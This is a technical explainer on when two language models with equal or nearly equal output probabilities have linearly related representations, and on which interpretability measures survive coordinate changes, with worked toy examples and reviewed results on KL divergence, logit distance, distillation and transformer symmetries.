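Both theorems require the probabilities to match exactly for every token after every context, including strings no one would write. A model and a rewritten copy of itself meet this requirement by construction, but two separately trained models are unlikely to. Roeder and colleagues report that trained networks come closer to linear equivalence as model size and training data increase, but Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small average difference between two models' probabilities doesn't guarantee similar hidden states.

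The theorems also treat h and u as unrestricted functions, as if a network could assign any vector to any context. If two real transformers give exactly the same probabilities, they are extended-linearly equivalent whatever their architectures, because the proof doesn't depend on the architecture. But a transformer may not be able to compute every equivalent pair of functions, so a real architecture may have less freedom than the theorems allow.

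Both models must also use the same vocabulary, which rules out many comparisons between models from different developers. Marconato and colleagues hypothesize that a similar result would hold for the tokens two vocabularies share.

Two separately trained models will agree if both reach the best possible value of the training objective and both can represent the true distribution of the text, because each has then learned that distribution. One obstacle is that developers fix the number of dimensions, d, before training. A model with d dimensions has an effective complexity of at most d, so it can't represent a distribution whose table of log-odds has a rank higher than d. For the same reason, two models that satisfy the diversity condition with different values of d can never give exactly the same probabilities.

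The other obstacle is that softmax probabilities are always above zero, however large the model is. A language model therefore gives every sequence of tokens some probability, but many sequences have zero probability in real text. For "man" to have zero probability after "Long live the", its logit would have to be infinitely far below the others, which is impossible with finite vectors. Marconato and colleagues conclude that models of this form are misspecified for such data, meaning that no choice of vectors reproduces it exactly, and that the theory may need to be extended to cover it.

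## Which linear properties survive a change of coordinates?

The parallelogram formed by man, woman, king and queen survives every change of coordinates, although the right angle between gender and royalty is lost in the one that turns the first toy model into the second. If a is the gender step and b the royalty step, the step from man to queen is a + b, and A⁻ᵀ(a + b) = A⁻ᵀa + A⁻ᵀb for every invertible A. Adding the same vector to every token moves the whole figure without changing its sides.

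### Three groups of maps

Yao and colleagues audit the quantities that researchers commonly compute from a network's vectors, and ask how large a change of coordinates each can undergo and keep its meaning. They use three groups of maps, of which each contains the next:

- Affine maps send h to Ah + t, where A is any invertible matrix and t any vector. They keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel.
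- Similarities are affine maps in which A is a rotation or reflection multiplied by a positive number. They also preserve angles.
- Isometries are similarities in which that number is 1. They also preserve lengths.

The table places some of these quantities beside the largest group that preserves them.

| Largest group | Quantities that survive | Example in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Affine maps | Exact rank, span, containment of one subspace in another, canonical correlations | The four tokens form a parallelogram |
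| Similarities | Cosines between directions, principal subspaces, linear CKA, nearest neighbours | Gender and royalty are at right angles |
| Isometries | Norms, distances, reconstruction loss | The gender step has length 1 |

If a model satisfies the diversity condition, its output probabilities determine its final hidden states and unembedding differences up to an invertible matrix. That matrix need not be a similarity, so the output probabilities determine the quantities in the top row but not those in the other rows.

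Rank belongs in the top row only if it is exact. Suppose a set of two-dimensional hidden states varies independently along the two axes, with variance 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. Its exact rank is 2, but in practice researchers often ignore directions with little variance. One rule might count only directions with variance above 0.1, and another only those with at least a tenth of the largest variance. Both give a rank of 1 here. Rescaling the states can change these approximate ranks, while the exact rank stays 2. Multiplying every hidden state by 10 raises the variances to 100 and 1, so the absolute threshold now gives 2 and the relative one still gives 1. Stretching only the second axis by 10 instead makes both variances 1, so both rules give 2.

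A change of coordinates usually moves a subspace, but the subspace keeps its dimension and the vectors inside it stay inside. This matters for concepts that need more than one direction. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, an affine change of coordinates keeps the seven points in a plane and in the same cyclic order. But it may squash the circle into an ellipse, so whether the days are evenly spaced depends on the inner product.

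### Comparing two sets of vectors

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two models' vectors for the same inputs. It finds a linear functional for each model so that the two resulting lists of numbers correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Rewriting a model replaces a functional w with A⁻ᵀw, which gives the same numbers on the new vectors, so the correlations don't change. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the two models' tables of dot products between inputs, after subtracting each model's average vector and adjusting for overall scale. Stretching one axis changes the dot products, so CKA is unchanged only by similarities (rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling).

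SVCCA, a popular variant of CCA, first discards the directions in which each model's vectors vary least. Stretching the coordinates can change which directions those are, and Yao and colleagues point out that the CCA step can't restore the invariance lost in this preprocessing.

Nearest neighbours depend on distances, so a change of coordinates can alter them. The tokens closest to king are man and queen in the first toy model, but woman and queen in the second, so anyone who read closeness as similarity of meaning would be misled.

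Too much invariance can prevent a measure from distinguishing models. Yao and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kornblith and colleagues for vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. If the vectors for the inputs are linearly independent in both models, some invertible matrix maps one model's vectors exactly onto the other's, so a measure that is invariant to all invertible linear maps must rate the models as identical, whatever they have learned. With 4,096-dimensional vectors, a sample of 1,000 sentences could be too small to tell any two models apart. Researchers who use such a measure need more inputs than dimensions, while those who use CKA have to justify their choice of inner product.

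### Lengths and learned dictionaries

Reconstruction loss is the least obvious entry in the bottom row. It is used to train sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate a vector as a weighted sum of as few feature directions as possible, drawn from a learned set called a dictionary. The loss is the squared Euclidean length of the difference between the vector and its approximation.

After a change of coordinates A, one can adjust the autoencoder's weights so that every feature keeps the same coefficient on every input. Each error e then becomes Ae, and all errors keep their original lengths only if A is an isometry. Suppose one dictionary leaves the error (1, 0) on some hidden state and another leaves (0, 2). Their squared-error losses are 1 and 4, so the first dictionary looks better. Stretching the first axis by a factor of 3 changes the errors to (3, 0) and (0, 2), with losses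 of 9 and 4, so the second now looks better. The same training procedure could therefore produce different features for two models with identical probabilities.

The penalty that keeps the coefficients sparse acts on the list of coefficients, not on the hidden state. If the penalty is the sum of their absolute values, even rotating the list can change it. The list (3, 0) has a penalty of 3, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives about (2.12, 2.12), with a penalty of 4.24. Among linear changes to the list, only reordering the coefficients and flipping their signs always preserve the penalty.

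### Parallel differences and proportional log-odds

The audit shows that parallelism survives a change of coordinates, but not what it means for the model's output. Marconato and colleagues answer this in their Lemma 8. Take four tokens, and let a = u(y₁) − u(y₀) and b = u(y₃) − u(y₂). The lemma states that a and b are parallel within 𝒩, the part of the unembedding space that contributes to the logits, if and only if there is a nonzero number β such that for every context x

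log [p(y₁|x)/p(y₀|x)] = β log [p(y₃|x)/p(y₂|x)].

The left side is h(x)·a and the right side is βh(x)·b, so the equation holds for every context exactly when the functional a − βb is zero on every hidden state. The projection onto 𝒩 sends an unembedding difference to zero under exactly the same condition. So the equation holds for every context if and only if a and βb have the same projection onto 𝒩.

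In the toy model, the log-odds of woman over man always equal those of queen over king, so β is 1 and the two steps are equal as well as parallel. The paper's example is the pair of steps from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest". If β were 2 for these, then whenever the odds of "luckiest" over "lucky" were 3 to 1, the odds of "easiest" over "easy" would be 9 to 1. The definition also allows a negative β, so steps in opposite directions count as parallel.

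The lemma holds whether or not the tokens mean anything. The differences between four meaningless strings could also be parallel, and this would still be a symmetry in the model's probabilities. Marconato and colleagues suggest that for real words, such symmetries probably reflect regularities in human text.

By their Theorem 15, two unembedding differences are parallel within 𝒩 in one model if and only if the corresponding differences are parallel within the corresponding subspace of every distribution-equivalent model. For differences between tokens, this follows from Lemma 8 because the lemma's equation contains only probabilities.

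Parallelism may not survive outside 𝒩. If we add a third dimension to the toy model and set the third entry of every hidden state to zero, the third entries of the unembedding vectors have no effect on the probabilities. We can then set queen's third entry to 7 and the others to 0. The step from man to woman is (1, 0, 0), and the step from king to queen is (1, 0, 7). These steps are about 82 degrees apart, but they are still parallel within 𝒩, the plane of the first two axes. This can happen only because the hidden states don't span all three dimensions. When the diversity condition holds, 𝒩 is the whole space, so differences that are parallel in one model are parallel in every equivalent model with the same number of dimensions.

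### Relational linearity

Parallelism is about pairs of tokens, but many interpretability claims are about properties of the preceding text, such as its language, that can be read from a hidden state. To cover these claims, Marconato and colleagues adapt a 2001 idea from Paccanaro and Hinton, who represented things as vectors and the relations between them as matrices.

They append a query q to a context x and look at the reply. The context might be "All roads lead to Rome", the query "Is the text written in English?", and the possible replies "yes" and "no". Write xq for the context followed by the query. The model computes one hidden state, h(x), before the question and another, h(xq), after it. Let Γ be a subspace of the unembedding differences, chosen to cover the replies of interest, which here is the line through u(yes) − u(no). The model linearly represents q on Γ if there are a matrix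 R and a vector r such that for every context x

P_Γ h(xq) = P_Γ (R h(x) + r),

where P_Γ is the orthogonal projection onto Γ. This property is called relational linearity. The projection makes the definition look as if it depends on the Euclidean inner product, but it doesn't. The equation requires only that every functional in Γ give the same number on h(xq) as on R h(x) + r.

Applying the functional u(yes) − u(no) to both sides gives

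log [p(yes|xq)/p(no|xq)] = w·h(x) + c,

with w = Rᵀ(u(yes) − u(no)) and c = r·(u(yes) − u(no)). So w is a linear probe. It reads off the hidden state how the model would answer the question, before anyone has asked it. With more than two replies, the same calculation gives one set of probe weights per reply, and a softmax turns their outputs into the probabilities of the replies.

Relational linearity also connects the query to the model's ordinary predictions. Suppose the query is whether the text is in English or Italian, and the functional u(Rome) − u(Roma) is one that R builds from the functionals in Γ. Then the log-odds of "Rome" over "Roma" as the next word after x equal a linear functional of the hidden state after the query, plus a constant. Marconato and colleagues call this property a relational linear subspace.

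The definition requires the equation to hold exactly for every possible string, so a trained model could at best come close. Hernandez and colleagues reported evidence in 2024 that hidden layers of particular language models behave this way for some relations, but other models with the same probabilities might not.

### All or none

Theorem 14 of Marconato and colleagues supplies the missing step, under two conditions. The easiest case to prove is that of two distribution-equivalent models that satisfy the diversity condition and have the same number of dimensions, so that h′ = Ah. Take any functional γ in Γ and its counterpart γ′ = A⁻ᵀγ. Then

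γ′·h′(xq) = γ·h(xq) = γ·(R h(x) + r) = γ′·(ARA⁻¹ h′(x) + Ar).

The second model therefore linearly represents the same query, with the matrix ARA⁻¹ and the vector Ar. The same argument applies with the models swapped, so either both models have the property or neither does. Probes convert by the rule for functionals, so they give the same readings in both models.

Without diversity, the theorem requires Γ to lie within 𝒩 and the functionals that R builds from those in Γ to lie within ℳ, the part of the hidden-state space that contributes to the logits. In the English example, w must therefore lie within ℳ.

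Otherwise, the property can hold in one model and fail in an equivalent one. In the three-dimensional toy model, the third entry stores the number of tokens and doesn't affect the next-token probabilities. Suppose we add the tokens "yes" and "no", and that after the query "Does the text have more than five tokens?" the log-odds of "yes" over "no" are the number of tokens in x minus 5.5. A linear probe with weights (0, 0, 1) reads these log-odds off h(x) exactly. Now suppose we replace the stored number with its square and leave the probabilities unchanged. For three contexts of 3, 4 and 5 tokens whose hidden states agree in the first two entries, the log-odds rise by 1 at each step, while the third entry goes from 9 to 16 to 25. A linear probe's output would change in proportion to the steps of 7 and 9, so no linear probe can match the log-odds in the new model.

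Marconato and colleagues also define a steering version, in which adding a displacement v to the hidden state changes the reply to one query but not to others. For yes-or-no queries, w₀·v must be nonzero for the probe w₀ of the chosen query, and w·v must be zero for every other probe w. Such a v exists exactly when w₀ isn't a weighted sum of the other probes. The condition printed in the paper is too weak because it compares w₀ with the other probes one at a time. In the toy model, no displacement can change the odds of queen over man while leaving both woman over man and king over man alone, because (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). In models that satisfy the diversity condition, this steering property also survives a change of coordinates, since (A⁻ᵀw)·(Av) = w·v.

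### A puzzle about principal component plots

Marconato and colleagues find evidence against the hypothesis that researchers keep finding only the linear properties that hold in all equivalent models. Researchers often use principal component analysis to plot high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions, and the lines joining related pairs are often parallel in these plots. Theorem 15 guarantees parallelism only within 𝒩, but the analysis uses the whole vectors, including any components that don't affect the output.

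Large idle components would distort the plots. In the three-dimensional toy model where queen's vector ends in 7, the first principal component accounts for about 97% of the variance and mostly reflects that idle entry. On a plot of the first two components, the man–woman and king–queen lines would be about 77 degrees apart. Marconato and colleagues conclude that the idle components must be small where the plots do show parallel lines. Something other than the probabilities must therefore influence which of the equivalent models training produces.

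They offer two explanations. The developer may have chosen a number of dimensions for which the diversity condition holds. There would then be no idle components, and parallelism in the whole space would be a shared property. Alternatively, the training algorithm or the architecture may favour some equivalent models over others.

Diversity would explain why the lines are parallel but not why they are visible. Every linear projection sends parallel vectors to parallel vectors, unless it sends them to zero. But an invertible matrix can shrink the gender direction until it contributes almost nothing to the variance, and it would then barely show in the first two principal components. A plot with clear parallel lines therefore suggests some selection even among diverse models. One of the plots the paper cites is weaker evidence, though, because it comes from the 2013 work on word2vec, whose vectors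 the theorem doesn't cover.

Jiang and colleagues had already proposed a mechanism for such selection. They study a simplified language in which each token stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and each context settles some of these and leaves the rest open. If a concept's log-odds are the same in every context that leaves it open, its unembedding differences are parallel, but only within the span of those contexts' hidden states, which is much the same limit as in Theorem 15.

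They then argue that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the loss, extends the parallelism to the whole space. Their proof covers a small part of the training problem, with one context in which the concept is present and one in which it is absent. Reducing the loss means pushing the probability of the wrong token towards zero, so the unembedding differences must keep growing. With the hidden states held fixed, each training step adds only multiples of the two hidden states to a difference. Any component outside their span keeps its starting size, while the rest grows without limit in a direction common to all the concept's token pairs. The components outside the span therefore become negligible by comparison, and the cosine between any two of these differences approaches 1, as needed to explain the plots.

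When the hidden states are trained as well, from suitable starting values, the unembedding differences also align with the difference between the two hidden states. This alignment is stronger evidence of selection, because no theorem about the output distribution implies it and the second toy model lacks it.

Jiang and colleagues simulated models with three to seven concepts and as many dimensions as concepts. They found an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 between unembedding differences and hidden-state differences for the same concept. The models had no transformer layers and only stored one vector for each context and each token, so the alignment must have come from training, not the architecture. Training with Adam instead of ordinary gradient descent gave a similar pattern.

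The effect was weaker in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta. Jiang and colleagues averaged the hidden-state differences between paired French and Spanish sentences and compared the result with unembedding directions for 27 concepts. The French–Spanish direction matched better than most of the others, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations. They attribute the gap to the complexity of natural language and to concepts that may need more than one dimension. Alternatively, full-scale training may select coordinates less strongly than training on their small problem does. The LLaMA-2 experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

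## What if two models agree only approximately?

Separately trained models almost never produce exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem about equal probabilities helps us compare them only if a small difference in probabilities implies a nearly linear relation between their representations. Whether it does depends on how we measure that difference.

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single context x, it is

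KL = Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x)/p′(y|x)], where the sum runs over all tokens y,

and the divergence between two models is the average of this over contexts. It is zero only if the models agree. Training reduces a divergence of this kind, because a language model's prediction loss equals the KL divergence from the true distribution of the text to the model, plus a constant that no model can change. If a small KL divergence guaranteed similar hidden states, enough ordinary training would make any two models nearly linearly equivalent. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that there is no such guarantee.

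### Nearly equal probabilities, unrelated hidden states

A new example with the same four tokens can illustrate the construction. It uses four contexts, each with a different likely next token. In the first model, the hidden states for these contexts point in the four compass directions. The second model swaps the positions of king and queen.

| Likely next token | Hidden state in the first model | Hidden state in the second model |
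|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| woman | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| king | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| queen | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

In both models, each token's unembedding vector is ρ times the hidden state in its row, so ρ is the length of the unembedding vectors. No matrix converts the first model's hidden states into the second's, because matching the first two rows would require the identity matrix, which leaves the hidden state for king at (−1, 0).

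The probabilities nevertheless become almost equal as ρ grows. In the context where man is likely, the logits of man, woman, king and queen are ρ, 0, −ρ and 0 in the first model and ρ, 0, 0 and −ρ in the second. Both models give man the same probability, which approaches 1, and they differ only on king and queen. When ρ is 10, the probability of man is 0.9999. King has a probability of about 2 in a billion in the first model and 45 in a million in the second, which is 22,000 times higher. The KL divergence weights each log ratio by the token's probability, so this difference adds little to it. The average divergence is 0.18 when ρ is 2, 0.033 when ρ is 5 and 0.00045 when ρ is 10.

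The disagreement determines whether a linear probe can detect gender. In the second model, the first entry of the hidden state minus the second is 1 when a male word is likely and −1 when a female word is likely, so a linear probe classifies gender perfectly. In the first model, the two male contexts lie on opposite sides of the origin along one line, and the two female contexts lie on opposite sides of it along another, so no linear probe can separate the male contexts from the female ones.

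Nielsen and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 generalizes this. For any dimension d ≥ 2, any vocabulary of at least d + 1 tokens and any ε > 0, there are two models whose KL divergence is at most ε but whose hidden states are not related by any invertible matrix. The hidden states stay fixed as ρ grows, so the mismatch doesn't shrink with the divergence. In the proof, no continuous function relates the two models' hidden states either, because some contexts lie arbitrarily close together on either side of the boundary between two tokens, and the swap rotates the hidden states on one side by 90 degrees while leaving the others in place.

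Contexts near such a boundary also limit the construction. The paper shows that the divergence goes to zero in each context, which is enough if there are finitely many contexts. But near a boundary two tokens are almost equally likely, and the swap can make one of them very unlikely. If the hidden states were spread evenly across the boundary, the average divergence would not go to zero as ρ grows. The construction therefore works only if most hidden states lie in clusters with gaps between them, which corresponds to confident predictions.

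Nielsen and colleagues also simulated pairs of two-dimensional models. They spaced the unembedding vectors evenly around a circle, placed hidden states near them, permuted the tokens to make the second model, and then increased ρ. They used the mean canonical correlation, the average of the correlations found by CCA, to measure how close the two models' hidden states were to a linear relation. It is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the two sets of vectors and 0 if they have no linear relation.

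| Length of unembedding vectors, ρ | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

A corollary extends the result to the training loss. If every context in the data has only one correct next token, both models' losses can come arbitrarily close to zero while their hidden states remain unrelated. In the compass example, both losses are about 0.00009 when ρ is 10.

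This assumption suits image classification better than text, because a short context such as "She is the" recurs in text with many different continuations. To reach low loss, a language model has to get the relative probabilities of those continuations right, so their log-odds are much more constrained than those of implausible tokens. Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible. In a vocabulary of 50,000, that leaves tens of thousands whose log-odds could change considerably with little effect on the loss.

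### Distances that count unlikely tokens

The KL divergence gives unlikely tokens almost no weight. One remedy is to compare log-odds directly. Nielsen and colleagues choose a pivot token y₀, compute each token's log-odds relative to it, and divide these by their standard deviation across contexts. They then measure how much the difference between the two models' standardised log-odds varies across contexts.

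This works because log-odds are linear in the hidden state. If the standardised log-odds of d suitable tokens differ between the models only by constants, the hidden states are related by an invertible linear map and a shift. The variance of the difference for a token is 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between its log-odds in the two models. In the compass example, the log-odds of king over man across the four contexts are −2ρ, 0, 2ρ and 0 in the first model and −ρ, −ρ, ρ and ρ in the second. Their correlation is 0.71 for every ρ, so lengthening the unembedding vectors doesn't change the measured mismatch.

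The full measure, called the log-likelihood variance distance, applies the same idea separately to the log-probabilities of each token and of the pivot. It then repeats the comparison with the roles of tokens and contexts exchanged, and takes the largest standard deviation. A further term, with a very small weight, compares the sizes of the log-odds in the two models so that the distance is zero only if the probabilities are equal. In the simulation, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001.

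Their Theorem 4.6 states that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the models' representations is at most 2dε. To compute the dissimilarity, they list d log-odds for each context in each model and standardise them. They then find matched pairs of directions along which the two models' lists vary together most strongly, and subtract the average covariance from 1. A result of 0 means the lists match up to a rotation and rescaling of their entries. Rewriting either model with a matrix A doesn't change the log-odds, so it doesn't change the result. The theorem gives the same bound for unembedding vectors.

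The factor of 2d comes from adding errors. The standardised log-odds combine two log-probabilities, each with an error of at most ε, so their difference has a standard deviation of at most 2ε and a variance of at most 4ε². The sum of d such variances is at most 4dε². A general inequality for such covariances requires multiplying this by d, which gives 4d²ε², and the square root is 2dε.

Dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d). This threshold is 0.25 in two dimensions but about 0.00065 in 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model. The bound is also loose. When Nielsen and colleagues added noise to a model's hidden states until the distance reached 0.25, the bound allowed a dissimilarity of 1, but the measured dissimilarity stayed below 0.1.

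Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, give a simpler alternative. They first centre the unembedding vectors so that the logits in each context sum to zero. The logit distance D is then the square root of the average, over contexts, of the summed squared differences between the two models' logits. They prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(dμ),

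where μ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of the d directions in which they vary. A small D therefore guarantees a nearly linear relation only if it is small compared with that weakest direction. In the compass example, D is ρ√2, which grows as the KL divergence shrinks. The bound then equals 0 for every ρ and guarantees nothing, while the actual mean canonical correlation is 0.5.

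The paper also shows that if a linear probe recovers a concept's probabilities exactly from the first model, some linear probe recovers them from the second with an error of at most a constant times D². The constant depends on how large the coefficients must be to write the first probe's weights as a linear combination of unembedding vectors.

A small KL divergence guarantees a small D if neither model ever gives a token a probability below some positive number τ, because D² is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even for a divergence of 0.0001, the upper bound on D² is more than 2,300. Nielsen and colleagues show that the bound's dependence on τ can't be improved, apart from logarithmic factors.

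### What trained classifiers do

The theorems show that badly mismatched pairs exist, but they don't show that training produces them. The earliest experiments were encouraging. In 2020, Roeder and colleagues simulated a classification task with 18 classes and two-dimensional representations. They labelled the data with a neural network and trained two more networks of the same architecture, so both could represent the true labelling function. The mean canonical correlation between the two networks' representations rose during training and reached its maximum after about 4,000 steps.

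Another experiment used pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. Given the top part of an image, each network had to pick out the matching bottom part from a set of alternatives. The networks' 64-dimensional representations became more linearly similar as training progressed, and retraining with more data or more hidden units, from 64 up to 8,192, also increased the similarity. These trends fit the theorem, but the experiments didn't measure how close the networks' probabilities were, so they can't show how close the probabilities must be for the representations to be linearly similar.

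The 2025 experiments on CIFAR-10 were less reassuring. Nielsen and colleagues trained ten classifiers from different random seeds, with two-dimensional hidden states so that they could plot them. Images of each category formed a cluster, but the order of the clusters varied between models. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one model and between automobiles and horses in another. These two models had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

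The permuted clusters resemble the construction in the proof, but the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.13, larger than in the first row of the simulation table. Their predictions therefore differed substantially, and the pair is not an example of nearly equal models with unrelated representations. It does show that similar loss is poor evidence of similar representations. The models also had only two dimensions for ten categories, and wider models might be less likely to arrange the categories in different orders.

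In all ten models, cats were next to dogs and automobiles were next to trucks, but airplanes were next to birds in only five. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that separating categories that are easy to confuse would hurt performance, whereas other categories have several equally good positions. This agrees with the limit on the construction near boundaries, where two answers are both plausible and the probabilities constrain the geometry more tightly.

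Their second experiment tested whether wider networks agree more closely. They drew 20,000 points from a two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution and divided the plane into slices around the origin, giving opposite slices the same label. They used 4, 6, 10 or 18 labels and networks with three layers of 16 to 256 units. They trained each combination from 20 random seeds and kept only models with over 90% accuracy. As width increased, both the log-likelihood variance distance between models and the dissimilarity of their representations fell on average, and the distance also varied less. The two measures rose and fell together even where the distance was too large for the theorem's guarantee to apply. This supports Roeder and colleagues' finding about size, though only for two-dimensional representations of an artificial task.

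### Copying a model's predictions

Distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce a "teacher" model's output. It gives a more direct test because it aims for closeness in probability. The standard method minimises the KL divergence. In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues compared this method with minimising the squared or absolute differences between logits. They trained five teachers and five students per teacher on each dataset.

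| Dataset and training target | Label accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, KL divergence | 0.999 | 0.580 |
| Synthetic, absolute logit difference | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Synthetic, squared logit difference | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100, KL divergence | 0.480 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100, absolute logit difference | 0.492 | 0.767 |
| CIFAR-100, squared logit difference | 0.493 | 0.763 |

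The synthetic task had seven labels and two-dimensional representations, while the CIFAR-100 task had 100 image categories and 50-dimensional representations. On the synthetic task, all the students labelled the data equally well, so accuracy did not reveal the difference in their representations.

A third dataset, SUB, contains artificial images of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. The teachers learned both the classes and the attributes, but the students copied only the class predictions. Linear probes on the students trained with KL divergence identified the attributes only slightly more often than the roughly 3% expected by chance. Probes on the students trained on absolute logit differences were 17 percentage points less accurate than probes on the teachers. The class logits therefore contained information about the attributes,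 mostly in differences that the KL students did not reproduce.

These results support logit matching as a method, but they are weaker evidence that two models with a small KL divergence can have very different representations. On the synthetic task and SUB, the students trained on logits also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. The KL students' representations may therefore be further from the teacher's partly because their optimisation was less successful. A cleaner test would compare the representations of students with the same KL divergence from the teacher.

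The paper also reports its own measure. It uses the matrix A implied by the unembedding vectors to predict the teacher's hidden states from the student's, then averages the squared error over every possible choice of tokens for computing A. This average is zero exactly when the two models give the same probabilities. Its other values depend on Euclidean length in the teacher's space, so rewriting the teacher model can change them. The mean canonical correlation doesn't have this problem, but it can equal 1 for both hidden states and unembedding vectors even when the models' probabilities differ, because CCA fits the two sets of vectors separately, whereas the theorem requires A for one and A⁻ᵀ for the other.

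### Evidence from language models

In the first of two comparisons of models trained on text, Roeder and colleagues (2020) trained a simple word-prediction model twice on a corpus of about a billion words, using two-dimensional vectors. After they fitted a linear map from one set of vectors to the other, the plotted points nearly coincided. With so few dimensions and so much data, the experiment was close to the theorem's ideal conditions.

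In the second experiment, Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four GPT-2 models of different sizes and recorded the vectors at the last layer and three earlier layers. They compared every pair of models using SVCCA, keeping 16, 64, 256 or 768 principal components. The last layer's vectors were much more strongly correlated between models than those from earlier layers. Roeder and colleagues took this as support for their theory, which covers only the last layer.

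The experiment is only indirect support. The four models have different widths, which rules out exactly equal probabilities if they satisfy the diversity condition, and the experiment didn't measure how far apart their probabilities are. SVCCA keeps only the leading components, so agreement among those components is little evidence about the rest. And the last layer might be more similar across models just because all four use it to predict the same tokens.

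Neither of Nielsen and colleagues' papers includes experiments on language models. A direct test would be to train two models of the same width on the same text from different random seeds, then measure the distance between their log-odds, including those of unlikely tokens. The next step would be to fit A to the hidden states for one set of contexts and check it on another. The test should also include checking whether A⁻ᵀ converts the unembedding differences, because A could fit the hidden states well even if the relation the theorem predicts didn't hold.

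## How much of this freedom does a real transformer have?

Multiplying every hidden state by an invertible matrix A, and compensating for A later in the computation, can give a model with the same probabilities but different angles. This doesn't show that the original transformer could have those angles with different weights and the same architecture. A weight matrix can absorb A, but a fixed operation between two weight matrices may make it impossible for the weights to compensate. How much freedom a transformer has therefore depends on where in the network we read the vectors.

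### Queries and keys

An attention layer moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Each of its several heads multiplies the vector at the current position by a matrix W_Q to get a query q, and the vector at each position it can attend to by a matrix W_K to get a key k. The dot product q·k determines how much weight each position receives.

An attention score has the same form as a logit and the same freedom. Replacing W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with Λ⁻ᵀW_K, for any invertible matrix Λ, leaves every score unchanged. Each head can have its own Λ, except that heads sharing one set of keys must also share Λ. Both matrices are ordinary weights, so a real transformer can be rewritten this way without changing the vectors that pass between layers.

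Many current models also use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which split each query and key into pairs of entries. RoPE rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. Λ must then give the same result whether we apply it before or after these rotations. Yao and colleagues show that this restricts Λ to one rotation and one positive scale factor per pair. For a head with 128 dimensions, the number of free parameters in Λ falls from 16,384 to 128.

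The scale factors alone can change angles. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are perpendicular. If we triple the first pair of entries in every key and divide the first pair in every query by three, the scores stay the same, but the keys become (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −1, 0), with a cosine of 0.8. *GaugeQuant* (2026) looks for coordinates that make a model easier to store at low precision. It finds the rotations that survive RoPE too few to be useful, but it doesn't consider the scale factors, which matter more for angles.

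KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues point out that it can discard the keys of different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function.

### Values and neurons

After weighting the positions, a head averages their value vectors and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Averaging is linear, so we can apply any invertible map to the values and undo it in the output matrix. RoPE doesn't act on values, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that this freedom doesn't depend on how a model encodes position.

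The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which leaves much less freedom. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which invertible matrices A have a counterpart B such that applying A before the nonlinear function is the same as applying B after it. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, A can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. For the sigmoid function, A can only reorder them. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) covers two functions common in transformers, GELU and SwiGLU. With GELU, rescaling a neuron changes what the network computes. SwiGLU multiplies two numbers for each neuron, and rescaling one of them leaves the output unchanged if the next weight matrix is rescaled inversely.

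Rescaling ReLU neurons changes the cosines between activation vectors but not the directions of the neuron axes. Godfrey and colleagues found some evidence in image networks that these axes matter for interpretation. In ResNet-50, fewer units matched a human concept when the researchers rotated the activations away from the neuron axes. Rotation made no difference in a version without a ReLU at that point, and it increased the number of matches in ConvNeXt, which also lacks a ReLU there. But both networks had far fewer matching units than the standard ResNet-50, which weakens the comparison.

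### The residual stream

Attention and MLP layers communicate through the residual stream, a vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) gives the usual argument that its coordinates are arbitrary. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through a weight matrix, so we could apply any invertible map to the stream and adjust the weight matrices to match.

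Normalization is an exception to this argument. Before each layer reads the stream, many current models apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector x by the root mean square of its entries, √(‖x‖²/d), and multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. Suppose for now that all the gains are 1. A rotation or reflection R doesn't change the length of x, so

RMSNorm(Rx) = Rx / √(‖Rx‖²/d) = R · RMSNorm(x).

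Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, use this to prove that we can rotate the whole stream without changing the model's function:

1. Replace every input embedding e, the vector with which the stream starts, with Re.
2. Replace every matrix W that reads from the normalized stream with WRᵀ. Rᵀ cancels R, so the layer receives the same input as before.
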